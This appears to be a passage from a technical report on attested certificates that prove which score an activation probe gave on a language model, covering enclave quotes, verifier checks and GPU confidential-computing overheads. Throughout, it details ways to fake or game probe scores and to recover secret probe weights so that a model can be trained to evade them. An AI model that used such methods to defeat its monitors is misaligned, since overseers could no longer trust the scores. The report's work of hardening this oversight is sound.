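where π is the system prompt, y is the output, and σ_in and σ_M are earlier signed statements about the inputs and the model. Because the hash covers those statements, a change to the model or to any input invalidates everything that follows. *KNOX* signs a hash of the weights, the input and the output, together with the evidence from the graphics processor. Both formats are for models that produce text, so neither has a place for a layer or a token position.

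The table shows a full certificate for the toy probe, with h = (1, 0.5, 0.8, 3), w = (0.5, −1, 2, 0) and b = −1. The hashes, keys and other identifiers are invented and shortened.

| Field | Value | What a reporter could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | probe-certificate/1 | Submit a record written under other rules, so that the verifier reads a logit of 0.4 as a score of 0.4, when the score is really 0.60 |
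| Checkpoint hash | 9c41…e07b | Credit a dishonest checkpoint with an honest one's score |
| Probe hash | 52fa…1d90 | Lower b from −1 to −3 and report 0.20 |
| Layer and token position | layer 20, final token | Read the activation at a point where the probe detects nothing |
| Input commitment | b803…77c2 | Attach a harmless prompt's score to a dangerous prompt |
| Score | logit 0.6, stored as 3f19999a | Write any number beside an otherwise genuine certificate |
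| Numeric precision | 32-bit throughout | Try several precisions and present whichever score falls below the threshold as the normal one |
| Nonce | 6e15…a4f8 | Answer today's question with last month's certificate |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 09:30 UTC | Pass off an old result as recent to readers who did not choose the nonce |
| Public key | 41d7…09be | Attach an honest enclave's quote to a record signed with the reporter's own key |
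| Signature | c26a…f513 | Edit any of the fields above |
| Quote | several kilobytes | Generate the key on an ordinary computer and sign whatever they like |

The signature covers every field above it. The quote covers the public key through the report data, which connects the record to the hardware. If the model has an adapter or other additions, the record must list those too.

Some of these fields overlap. A complete probe file already specifies the layer and the rule for choosing a token, so the probe hash commits the reporter to both. The separate field still helps a verifier who holds only the hash of a secret probe, and it records which token the rule selected in this prompt.

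The record stores the logit because the score loses information at the extremes. In 32-bit arithmetic, logits of 20 and 40 both give a score of exactly 1. The verifier can compute the score from the logit but cannot always recover the logit from the score.

The time is the least reliable field in the record because an enclave usually gets the date from its host, which the reporter controls. The signed time is therefore only the reporter's claim. A verifier can use its own clock to bound when the record was signed. If it sends a fresh nonce at 10:00 and receives the certificate at 10:05, the program signed the record between those two times.

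### Writing numbers as bytes

Hashes and signatures work on bytes, and the same number can have several byte representations. A canonical encoding is a rule that allows exactly one. Without it, two correct programs can produce different hashes from the same result, and a dishonest reporter can blame a real mismatch on formatting.

The order of the bytes is the most obvious choice. As a 32-bit number, the toy logit of 0.6 is the four bytes 3f, 19, 99 and 9a, which many processors store in reverse. A reader who assumes the wrong order gets roughly −6 × 10^−23, effectively zero, and computes a score of 0.50 instead of 0.65.

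Rounding differences are harder to see. Exact arithmetic gives a logit of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, but a computer using 64-bit floating-point numbers gets 0.6000000000000001, because 1.6 has no exact binary form. This result is the next 64-bit number after the one closest to 0.6, yet their hashes are unrelated. Duddu and colleagues avoid this problem by banning floating-point numbers from their records and writing the values as text. Text needs a formatting rule, since 0.6, 0.60 and 6e-1 are different strings. Fixing the number of bits and storing the exact bit pattern is simpler.

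The usual floating-point standard has both a positive and a negative zero. A zero weight times a negative activation gives negative zero, which compares as equal to ordinary zero but has a different first bit and therefore a different hash. The program can convert negative zero to ordinary zero before it signs.

NaN, short for "not a number", is more dangerous. Undefined operations produce it, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, and sums can reach infinity when 16-bit arithmetic overflows. Any comparison between NaN and a threshold is false, so a program that flags inputs scoring above 0.5 will let a NaN through as if the probe had found nothing. A reporter who knows a prompt that causes an overflow could use it to pass the test. NaN also has millions of possible bit patterns in 32-bit form. The program should sign an explicit error instead of a score so the failure stays visible.

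The encoding must also make clear where each field ends. If the program just joins the digits, layer 1 and token 23 give the same string, "123", as layer 12 and token 3. Fixed-length fields prevent this. A verifier should check the signature on the bytes it received before interpreting them, and should not rebuild them from the displayed values.

### Prompts that somebody could guess

A reporter may want to publish a certificate without revealing the prompt, for instance because the prompt contains a customer's data or belongs to a secret test set. Publishing a plain hash of the prompt keeps it secret only if nobody can guess the prompt. Duddu and He's statement that hashes of private values "reveal nothing about their plaintext" is true only under this condition.

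If the prompt is a standard question with a six-digit patient number in it, there are only a million possible prompts. One graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so an outsider can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. The same attack works on any prompt from a public list. It doesn't work on the weights of a large model because nobody can enumerate the possible weights.

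The remedy is a salted commitment,

c = Hash(r ‖ x)

where x is the exact sequence of tokens that the model reads, including any question the developer appended, and r is a salt, here 32 random bytes. An outsider who does not know r would have to guess it along with the prompt, which is hopeless. To reveal the prompt to an auditor later, the reporter hands over r and x, and the auditor recomputes c. The reporter cannot substitute another prompt at that point, because they would need a different pair with the same hash. Duddu and He do recommend salting the leaves of their Merkle tree, where each participant sees hashes that belong to others.

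The program needs a fresh salt each time it scores a prompt. If it reuses one, identical prompts give identical commitments, and an observer can tell that a prompt has recurred. But fresh salts also hide repetition from the verifier, so a reporter could certify the same harmless prompt a thousand times and present the results as a thousand different tests. An auditor who can open a random sample of the commitments would probably catch this. The program could also detect it by keeping a list of the prompts it has scored and recording any repeats.

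### Replay

Replaying an old certificate does little damage when the prompt is fixed, because a new run should give the same score. It matters more when the model writes the text that the probe reads, because each run then produces different text. A reporter could keep the certificate from one favourable run and submit it whenever anyone asks, or submit it a thousand times to a verifier who asked for a thousand runs.

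A nonce in the quote does not prevent the reuse of an old answer, because the program obtains the quote when it starts, perhaps weeks before the verifier asks anything. The signed record must also contain a nonce. Duddu and He include a nonce from the verifier in every signed statement, so an old answer fails the check.

*KNOX* addresses a different problem, the missing record. It supervises AI agents and links the records of a run into a chain:

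c_i = Hash(c_(i−1) ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of record i, seq_i is its sequence number, and c_(i−1) is the previous value in the chain. If someone deletes the second of three records, swaps two or edits one, the final value changes and no longer matches the quote. But the published formats contain no nonce, so an entire old run would still verify. The nonces that Duddu and He use reveal a stale record but not a missing one. A probe certificate can include both a nonce and a sequence number with almost no overhead.

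Neither field stops the reporter from starting a second enclave with the same program. The second enclave would have its own key, quote and sequence starting at 1, and the reporter could show the verifier whichever of the two gave better results. No field in a single record can prevent the reporter from publishing only favourable certificates.

### Restarts and leaked keys

The private key disappears when the enclave stops, so after a restart the program generates a new one and obtains a new quote. Old certificates can still be checked because each one includes the matching public key and quote.

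A developer could keep one key across restarts by sealing it, which means storing an encrypted copy that only the same program on the same chip can open. SGX supports this, but it has little benefit for probe certificates, since a new quote takes milliseconds while loading and hashing a large model takes minutes. Keeping a key for years would also give an attacker more time to extract it.

How easily a reporter can use a restart to hide a result depends on when the program requests the quote. *KNOX* requests it at the end of a run, and the quote covers the final value of the chain and the public key. If the machine crashes or the operator kills it, the whole run in memory is lost, including partly finished attestations. Verifiers treat a surviving fragment without a quote as an unfinished run, so a reporter who learned of a bad score before the end could shut the machine down to hide it.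 If the program instead obtains the quote at the start, each record is complete as soon as the program signs it. The reporter can still withhold a record, but a later record from the same key will reveal the gap in the sequence.

If the private key leaks, whoever holds it can sign any score for any prompt. They can also answer new nonces, so freshness checks no longer help. The quote will still verify, because it only shows that the key originated in a sound enclave. The leak may also go unreported, because the party who would report it owns or rents the machine, benefits from the leak, and may well have stolen the key.

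A leaked key also casts doubt on the genuine certificates signed with it. A thief can backdate the time field and invent sequence numbers, so nobody can tell an old genuine record from a new forgery unless the verifier received the record, or a public log listed it, before the leak. Even those records are of limited use if nobody knows when the leak occurred. Two different records with the same key and sequence number would at least prove that something had gone wrong.

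Short key lifetimes limit the damage from an extracted key. At the start of an audit, the verifier can ask the reporter to restart the enclave with the verifier's nonce in the new quote, and can refuse any record that arrives after the audit ends. A key that the reporter extracts a month later then can't deceive that verifier, though it could still deceive readers who see the certificates for the first time.

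Using one quote per result, or one per batch, removes the enclave-held key and with it this risk. Both arrangements still depend on the key the hardware uses to sign its quotes. Duddu and colleagues leave that key's protection to the manufacturer, and *KNOX* excludes attacks that need physical access to the machine, although a reporter with its own servers has that access.

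## What the verifier checks before trusting the score

A probe certificate consists of a record, a signature and a quote, a few kilobytes in total. The reporter supplies all three and may be lying, so the verifier can only test them against things it did not get from the reporter, such as the chip maker's root key, a nonce it chose and the measurement of a program it has reason to trust.

### The acceptance procedure

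Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, set out six steps for checking an AMD attestation report. A probe certificate needs more, because the verifier must also check the graphics processor and the signed record. It should reject the certificate if any of these checks fails:

1. Follow the key certificates from the quote's signature up to the vendor's root key, and look for them in the vendor's revocation lists. This stops a reporter who writes a quote on an ordinary computer and signs it with a home-made key. It also stops one who uses a leaked chip key, if the vendor knows about the leak. The verifier must already hold a copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one.
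2. Require a firmware version at or above a chosen floor. This stops a reporter who deliberately runs old firmware with a published security hole.
3. Confirm that debug mode is off. Debug mode gives the host access to the enclave's memory, so a reporter could lower the toy probe's third activation from 0.8 to −0.2 while the correct program was running.
4. Compare the measurement with a reference value. This stops a reporter who runs a different program, such as one that prints 0.20 for every input.
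5. Check the graphics processor's attestation report, and confirm that it comes from the processor the enclave was using. This stops a reporter who has doctored hardware return false activations.
6. Hash the record's public key with its tag and nonce, and compare the result with the report data. This stops a reporter who signs with their own key and attaches an honest enclave's quote.
7. Find the verifier's own nonce in the record. This stops the replay of an old result. Only a reader who chose the nonce can make this check.
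8. Verify the record's signature over the exact bytes received. This stops anyone from changing 0.65 to 0.20 after the enclave has signed.
9. Compare the checkpoint and probe hashes with the expected ones. This stops a reporter who presents a true certificate about a different model, or about a probe with a lower b.

If the auditor's test prompts are secret, the auditor should finish checking the hardware, the program and the key before sending any prompt. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing enclave gateways for language models because clients verify them only after sending the text of their requests.

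### Tying the graphics processor to the enclave

The graphics processor has its own chain of key certificates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential processors, lists five, two from the processor itself and three, including the root, from NVIDIA's driver. The verification software checks online whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, then reads a report that contains measurements of the processor's firmware and identifies its driver.

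A valid report from a graphics processor does not show which enclave was using that processor. A reporter could keep one honest graphics processor to answer attestation requests while the enclave worked with a doctored one. Putting the same nonce in the enclave's report and the graphics processor's report shows only that both are recent. The measured program should therefore fetch the graphics processor's report itself, over the encrypted link that will carry the weights, and stop if the report fails verification. Chantasantitam and colleagues similarly require the confidential virtual machine to obtain the evidence from its graphics processor. If the program also signs a hash of that report, the verifier knows which report the program relied on. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for clusters of confidential machines, includes the graphics processor's evidence in each machine's combined report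 and checks it alongside the main processor's measurement.

Standards for joint reports are still drafts. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which an attestation service gives a single verdict on a virtual machine and its graphics processors. The verdict is intended to be all-or-nothing, but the field that states whether the components are provably bound together is optional and can be set to "unknown". A verifier of probe certificates should require it to be "true". The draft also assumes that graphics processors do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, but large models running across several processors usually rely on such links.

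A machine that hasn't been tampered with can also fail this check. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatched measurement. A verifier that routinely excuses such failures will eventually accept a GPU that has been tampered with.

### Two certificates that should fail

Suppose the toy probe gives 0.65 and the reporter wants to report 0.20. The reporter starts an honest enclave with the verifier's nonce, obtains a genuine quote and then ignores the enclave. On a laptop, they generate their own key, copy the expected hashes into a record, add the nonce and a logit of −1.4, and sign it.

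The certificate chain, firmware version, debug setting, measurement and graphics processor report all pass, because they describe a real enclave running the right program. The record's signature is valid under the public key in the record. Only the comparison with the report data fails, because the record contains the laptop's public key, which doesn't match the hash of the enclave's public key in the quote. A verifier that checked only the validity of the quote and signature would accept the false score.

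Suppose the reporter writes a program that generates its key inside the enclave and puts the key's hash in the report data, but signs any number the operator gives it. This time the quote covers the signing key. The nonce and the hashes pass because the operator fills in those fields, and the graphics processor's report is genuine even though the processor computed nothing. The only check that fails is the comparison of the measurement with the reference value. If the verifier got the reference value from the reporter, that check passes too.

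### Where reference values come from

The best way to get the reference value is to calculate it from the program's source code. The verifier, or someone it trusts, reads the code, builds it and calculates the measurement that the hardware should record. For AMD machines, Asad and colleagues recommend the tool sev-snp-measure, which calculates the measurement from the firmware, the kernel and its settings, the initial RAM disk and the number of virtual processors. Running the same software on a virtual machine with more processors therefore requires a new reference value.

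Calculating the expected hash from source works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. The bytes can differ if the compiler's output varies, a dependency has no fixed version or a binary contains a timestamp. Any difference produces a hash unrelated to the expected one, so the verifier cannot tell whether the cause was a harmless timestamp or a back door.

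Large companies find this difficult too. Meta runs enclaves that process WhatsApp messages for AI features such as summaries. Trail of Bits audited the service's security and reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta has made progress but full reproducibility remains a challenge. NCC Group (2025) audited the same service separately and concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation.

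Few verifiers will build an entire system image themselves, but they can rely on independent rebuilders, organisations that build each release from source and publish the resulting measurement. If several unrelated rebuilders get the same measurement as the developer, the developer is very unlikely to have added code that is missing from the published source. The main exception is if they all used the same corrupted compiler. Cohere says its enclave software is open source and reproducibly built, so that outsiders can repeat the build.

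Rebuilders confirm that a measurement matches particular source code, but somebody still has to read that code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their own gateway to 851 lines and tested how well AI coding agents could audit it. One agent found eight of the ten planted faults, and another found all ten. This is encouraging for small programs, but a program that runs a large model is much longer, and a developer who wants to hide a fault may do it better than researchers testing a tool.

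A public log of released builds helps guard against a reporter who publishes a sound program for everyone to inspect but gives one verifier the measurement of a different program. If verifiers accept only measurements that appear in an append-only log, the reporter has to log the second program too, which leaves a permanent public record. This deters the fraud only if people look at the entries. Cohere's client software installs a new list of approved measurements only after checking a signature that ties the list to Rekor, a public log. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar step, in which the app compares the enclave's measurements with a third party's record.

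The verifier also needs a recent copy of the log, since a developer may have withdrawn a build after finding a fault in it. NCC Group found that WhatsApp's system didn't check for this freshness. An attacker could have kept running an outdated, vulnerable image indefinitely, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. Meta fixed the problem during the audit.

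The list of reference values needs as much protection as the vendors' root keys but does not always get it. Secret Network's *Trust Model* describes the blockchain project's verification tool, which has fingerprints of Intel's and AMD's roots built in. When a measurement is not on its list, the tool downloads an updated list from GitHub and relies on the web connection to authenticate it. Anyone able to change that list could approve a program that signs any number it is given.

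Verifiers can also approve a signer instead of individual measurements. On AMD hardware, the person who prepares a virtual machine can sign its expected measurement in advance. The chip will not complete the launch if the actual measurement differs, and later reports include a hash of the signer's key. This is convenient for software that changes often. It would suit probe certificates only if an independent auditor held the signing key, because a reporter who held it could approve any software.

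### When the inference code is secret

A developer may refuse to publish its inference code, for instance because the code reveals the model's architecture. The verifier then cannot calculate a reference value to compare with the enclave's measurement. The developer can supply one, but *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a match would show only that something with that measurement is running. Sandboxing the code would protect the signing key, but the code could still falsify the score, as could code hidden in a checkpoint file.

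The developer could show the code privately to an auditor, in which case everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Imamura proposes using attested software for this job, an approach called property-based attestation. The developer runs two public tools inside enclaves and gives them the secret source code. A build tool, based on earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the code and attests to

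(Hash(source), Hash(build settings), measurement of the compiled program)

An audit tool analyses the same source code and attests to

(Hash(source), Hash(build settings), Hash(private aids), audit settings, verdict)

The private aids may include a formal proof that the code has some property. The verifier checks both quotes and confirms that the two statements contain the same source hash and the same build-settings hash. It then compares the measurement in the build statement with the one in the running enclave's quote. If everything matches, the running program comes from the source code that received the audit verdict. The verifier sees the audit settings, the verdict and some hashes, but none of the code.

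The verifier must be able to compute the measurements of the two tools, so the tools need either source code that builds reproducibly or published binaries. Otherwise the verifier would have to trust whoever supplied the reference values.

For a probe certificate, the most useful property to verify would be that only the probe's output can reach the score field. It would also be useful to verify that the private key never leaves the enclave and that the program builds the model from the same bytes it hashed. Formal verification might establish these properties, but Imamura's prototype checks much less. It runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for known risky patterns, inside an SGX enclave. Bandit would flag code that loads a pickle file, but not code that signs any number it receives.

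Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones, and recommends that verifiers specify the audit settings they require. But the developer then knows the test in advance and can rewrite the code until it passes. This is a serious weakness when the test is an AI reviewer with a published prompt, because a developer could disguise the same back door in thousands of ways and submit the version that the reviewer misses. Formal proofs don't have this problem, since code that passes really has the property being proved.

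### Who does the checking

Verifiers often delegate some of these checks to a service. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, RFC 9334, calls the party that appraises the evidence the "verifier" and the party that acts on the result the "relying party". The verifier of a probe certificate is the relying party in RATS terms, whether or not it also appraises the evidence.

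RATS defines two ways to deliver the evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and has it appraised. In the passport model, the attested machine first obtains a signed verdict from an appraiser and then shows it to anyone who asks. Cohere uses the background-check model for its AMD machines, where software on the customer's side sends a nonce and appraises the evidence that comes back. It uses the passport model for its Intel machines, where a service called Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

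A published probe certificate should include the raw quote even when a passport token accompanies it. The passport seems convenient for a certificate that may have thousands of readers, but its verdict reflects only what the appraiser knew that day. If researchers find a firmware vulnerability a year later, the old token will still record the machine as sound. With the raw quote, later readers can apply newer revocation lists and require a higher minimum firmware version.

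The appraiser also applies whatever policy its customer has registered. Cohere registers its list of approved measurements with Intel, and the token includes the policy's name and hash. A dishonest reporter could register a policy that approves a program that signs any number, and Intel would truthfully report a match. The verifier has to check that the policy's hash matches the hash of a policy it has examined, so it needs a trustworthy reference value even when Intel is the appraiser.

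Delegating verification to a cloud provider requires more trust. In *Bellerophon*, Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift describe commercial deployments at Microsoft and Amazon in which the provider both verifies the enclaves and manages the customers' secrets. Customers must therefore trust the company whose machines the enclave was supposed to protect them from. This may be acceptable if the provider is independent of the reporter, but Google was not independent in Trask and colleagues' pilot. Google says in its security report on Intel TDX 1.5 that customers who delegate verification "must ultimately own that decision".

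Using Intel Trust Authority doesn't require the verifier to trust another company, since anyone who accepts a TDX quote already relies on Intel's keys. But it adds a running service that can have bugs or dishonest operators, and Jegan and colleagues call it a large addition to the trusted computing base. According to Cohere, Intel will supply quotes to show that the service's own software ran unmodified in SGX enclaves. These quotes offer some protection against a rogue operator, but not against a flaw in Intel's hardware.

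NVIDIA's services are harder to avoid. NVIDIA runs one that appraises graphics processors, one that supplies reference values for them and one that answers revocation queries. Cohere's AMD customers appraise all the other evidence on their own machines but use NVIDIA's verdict for the graphics processor. If a bug or a break-in made the appraisal service issue a false verdict, they could not tell it from a true one. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verdict includes details such as whether a certificate has expired and whether the revocation answer was fresh. A verifier should check these as well as the overall result.

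A verifier that checks the graphics processor's report locally doesn't need NVIDIA's verdict, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. It can't rebuild the firmware to confirm the reference values, because the firmware is proprietary. Local checking does avoid relying on the keys for NVIDIA's appraisal service. Secret Network says its tool has no built-in root key for that service because NVIDIA doesn't publish one, so the tool trusts the keys it downloads over the web. Someone who could impersonate NVIDIA's website to the verifier could therefore get a fake processor approved.

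### Checks that real verifiers have missed

In WhatsApp's system, the app on the user's phone verifies Meta's enclaves before sending them any messages. Trail of Bits found 28 problems before launch, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly addressed four. It did not fix the remaining eight, which were all low-severity or informational.

One serious problem was that the attestation report contained no nonce. An attacker who compromised a single enclave could have saved its report and connection keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta now includes a random value from the client's connection in every report.

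Meta's app originally checked the firmware version using the number in the report. AMD chips derive their signing key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, and AMD's certificate for the key lists that version. Suppose the minimum accepted version is 12 and the attacker's machine runs version 8, which has a known vulnerability. The attacker can make the compromised firmware write "12" in the report, but the certificate still lists 8. Meta's app now reads the version from the certificate, so it detects the false number unless the attacker has extracted the chip's secret.

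Even a perfect comparison of measurements would not have detected two other problems. WhatsApp's enclaves loaded a settings file after the hardware took its measurement, and an insider could have used that file to make the system run a library of their choice. In a probe program, such a library could overwrite the score. The host could also supply false tables describing the machine's hardware, which would have given a fake device access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings, and its bootloader verifies the tables.

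Rebuilding the image would have revealed neither problem, because the image was correct. The source code reviewer therefore has to find every unmeasured input the program accepts. The full audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), also found models stored in the risky pickle format. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) proposes measuring every input an enclave receives while it runs, so that a verifier can detect unexpected ones. The current version requires the verifier to know all the inputs, which is a problem when they include secret weights.

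The software that checks the certificate chain can itself be faulty. On Intel machines, an Intel program called the Quoting Enclave signs the quotes, and Intel publishes a signed description of the genuine version. NVD's *CVE-2026-22696 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in dcap-qvl, a library that verifies these quotes. Versions before 0.3.9 downloaded the description without checking its signature, so an attacker could substitute a description of their own quoting program and then sign quotes with any measurement and any report data. The entry lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. A verifier that accepted probe certificates using an affected version should recheck the stored quotes with a corrected one.

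Valid certificates pass even when the verifier's software is missing a check, so they can't reveal the omission. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means feeding a system bad inputs to see whether it rejects them. The verifier can prepare a set of probe certificates that each have one fault, such as a revoked key, debug mode switched on, an old nonce or a GPU report from another machine. The software should reject each one and give the right reason.

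## Running the model and the probe on confidential hardware

To certify a probe result, the enclave has to run the model on graphics processors (GPUs) in a machine that the reporter may own. Recent hardware makes this possible, with an overhead that depends heavily on the software.

### How a GPU joins the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to add an accelerator to an enclave. Either the accelerator has its own protected mode, or the enclave on the main processor extends its protection to an accelerator without one. The second is a poor fit for a probe certificate because the reporter may control the accelerator, which cannot attest to its own firmware.

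NVIDIA's server GPUs have had a protected mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, also has it. This mode blocks the host from reading the GPU's memory. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and establishes secret keys with the GPU, and the two then encrypt what they send each other.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes how data moves between an enclave and a GPU. A GPU normally reads the main processor's memory directly, but it can't read an enclave's memory, which is encrypted with a key the GPU doesn't have. The main processor therefore encrypts a copy of each message for the GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory outside the enclave. The GPU fetches the copy and decrypts it, and results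 return the same way. The operator can read the bounce buffer, but its contents are encrypted, and any change to them makes the decryption check fail.

Inside the GPU, the weights and activations are unencrypted and the arithmetic runs at full speed. The delays come from crossing the link. They affect commands as well as data, because the main processor tells the GPU which operation to run next, and a single forward pass can take hundreds or thousands of these launches. Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, timed the crossings on a B300:

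| Operation | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Launch one GPU operation | 7.4 microseconds | 26 microseconds |
| Launch one and wait for its result | 14 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Copy data from pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4 to 11 GB/s |
| Copy data from ordinary memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

The operating system locks pinned memory in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. Pinned memory is normally faster than unpinned memory, but it is slower in confidential mode. Verma and Drean don't know why, but guess that NVIDIA has not optimised that path. The choice affects how long a model takes to load. If nothing ran in parallel, a 744-gigabyte checkpoint would take about 50 seconds to load at 15 gigabytes per second and about three minutes at 4 gigabytes per second.

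### Splitting a model across several GPUs

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 744-gigabyte model needs at least six of them. In the most common arrangement, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of each result. The GPUs then add their parts together over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, before the next layer can start.

Someone can also interfere with the score by changing data as it passes between GPUs. Suppose two GPUs contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to the toy probe's third activation, which makes 0.8. If someone changes the second contribution to −0.7 in transit, the activation becomes −0.2 and the probe gives 0.20 instead of 0.65, even though both GPUs are genuine and both attestation reports are valid.

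Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, but Hopper GPUs don't. According to Verma and Drean, Hopper's confidential mode isolates the GPUs as a group and includes the switch that connects them in the trusted hardware, but data travels between them unencrypted. An operator with only software access can't read that data, but a reporter with its own servers might be able to. A verifier of a multi-GPU certificate should therefore ask which GPU generation produced it. The measured program must also check a report from every GPU and, on Hopper, evidence about the switch.

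Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds little delay. In confidential mode, each exchange takes an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell, which encrypts this traffic, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which does not, so most of the delay must come from something else. Verma and Drean attribute it to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Blackwell's GPUs also have to add up their partial results themselves, because the switch that does this in ordinary mode lies outside the trusted boundary.

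Each token needs more exchanges when more GPUs share a model. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a very large open-weight model, and found that with a single request it ran at 59 per cent of its ordinary speed across four GPUs and 46 per cent across eight. With 128 requests at once, it ran at 73 per cent across four and 68 per cent across eight.

### Copying activations during the forward pass

Inference servers normally throw activations away as soon as the next layer has used them. To read them, a program attaches a hook, a small piece of code that runs when a chosen layer finishes. vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adds hooks to vLLM, a widely used inference server. It works roughly as follows:

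1. A request names the layers whose activations it wants.
2. The tool attaches a hook to each of those layers.
3. vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one forward pass, so the hook looks up which tokens belong to which request and picks out the right ones.
4. The hook copies their activations from the GPU to the main processor's memory.
5. When the request finishes, the tool discards any surplus tokens and attaches the activations to the response.

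With tensor parallelism, every GPU has the same complete residual stream after the GPUs sum their partial results, so the hook needs to copy it from only one GPU.

The copy in step 4 goes from the GPU over an encrypted link to the confidential virtual machine, so it stays inside the enclave. A probe program could stop after that step, apply the probe and discard the activations. In step 3, the program would have to identify the boundaries between requests correctly. If it got one wrong, it would sign one prompt's score under another prompt's commitment, and the certificate would still pass every check.

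vllm-lens can also add steering vectors, so a program that issues certificates should leave that part of the tool out of its measured image.

### Why the activations should stay inside

A reporter could run the model in an enclave, export the activations and apply the probe on a laptop. The score would then be no more trustworthy than one reported without an enclave, because the reporter could change it. Instead, the enclave could sign the activations so that the verifier could apply the probe. That would be sound, but it would reveal a great deal about the model.

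A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces 1.28 megabytes of activations per token, or 1.28 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. The probe's logit takes up four bytes. Even a single layer's activations reveal the model's width, and developers may consider a model's size sensitive. With enough prompts and matching activations, a competitor could try to train a model that imitates this one's internal activations.

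Exported activations are also a risk to the auditor. If they reach a developer who is not supposed to see the test prompts, the developer can run guessed prompts through its own copy of the model and look for matching activations. This is the same attack as guessing a prompt from its unsalted hash.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies a similar rule to text, where the enclave signs the output before releasing it. For a probe, the program would apply the probe and sign the record inside the enclave, then release only the record.

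Releasing only scores doesn't protect the model if the verifier may choose any probe it likes. With the toy activation h = (1, 0.5, 0.8, 3), a probe with w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and b = 0 has the logit

w·h + b = 1

which is simply the first activation. Three more probes of this kind reveal the other three. For the larger model, 8,000 probes would recover one layer's activations for one token exactly. A developer can prevent this by approving each probe in advance, by limiting how many probes may score the same prompt, or by having the program release only whether the score exceeded a threshold. The last option gives away least, but the verifier then can't tell a narrow pass from a clear one.

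Scores can leak the probe too. An auditor may want to keep its probe secret so that the developer can't train a model to evade it. The developer can compute h for any prompt it knows, and each logit it sees then gives one equation,

w·h + b = logit

in which only w and b are unknown. The toy probe has five unknowns, so five suitable prompts are enough to find them all. A probe on 8,000 activations needs 8,001, which a large evaluation could easily supply. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the prompts secret as well, or by receiving the individual scores privately and publishing only a summary.

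An auditor also needs the model's activations on labelled examples to train a probe, so if the model is closed, training should take place in the enclave too. The trained probe's weights reveal the model's width and a direction that separates honest from deceptive activations, so the probe can also stay in the enclave, with only its hash included in the certificate.

Secret prompts are encrypted on their way to the enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system in which the user's machine creates a new key pair for each session and derives a shared secret with an enclave that uses an H100. The group built this itself because it found no existing code that protected the whole route.

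### Activation capture on a 744-billion-weight model

The largest published test of activation capture in confidential mode dealt with in this field so far comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200s with vllm-lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, published this breakdown in June 2026:

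| Configuration | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vllm-lens, also without CUDA Graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds come from a run on a model that is not named in the post. The post's text gives a slowdown of 33 to 38 per cent for GLM-5.1, but its table lists only 33.4 per cent for that model and 38.3 per cent for the unnamed one. The better-supported figure for GLM-5.1 is therefore 33.4 per cent. The post is a vendor's summary of Pour Demain's technical brief, and it is unclear from the post whether the higher figure was ever measured on GLM-5.1.

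vLLM repeats nearly the same sequence of GPU operations for each token it generates. It records the sequence once, as a CUDA Graph, and then replays it with one command per token instead of hundreds. A replay runs only on the GPU, so it skips any Python code, including the hooks. vllm-lens therefore has to turn CUDA Graphs off, and the CPU goes back to launching every operation separately, which is known as eager mode.

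Each of those launches takes longer in confidential mode. The second row of the table isolates this effect, showing a slowdown of 33.1 per cent with eager mode but no hooks. The hooks add at most a few percentage points, and even that may be partly noise, since in ordinary mode the run with hooks was slightly faster than the run without them. In separate tests, Verma and Drean saw a similar effect, with eager mode adding roughly 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

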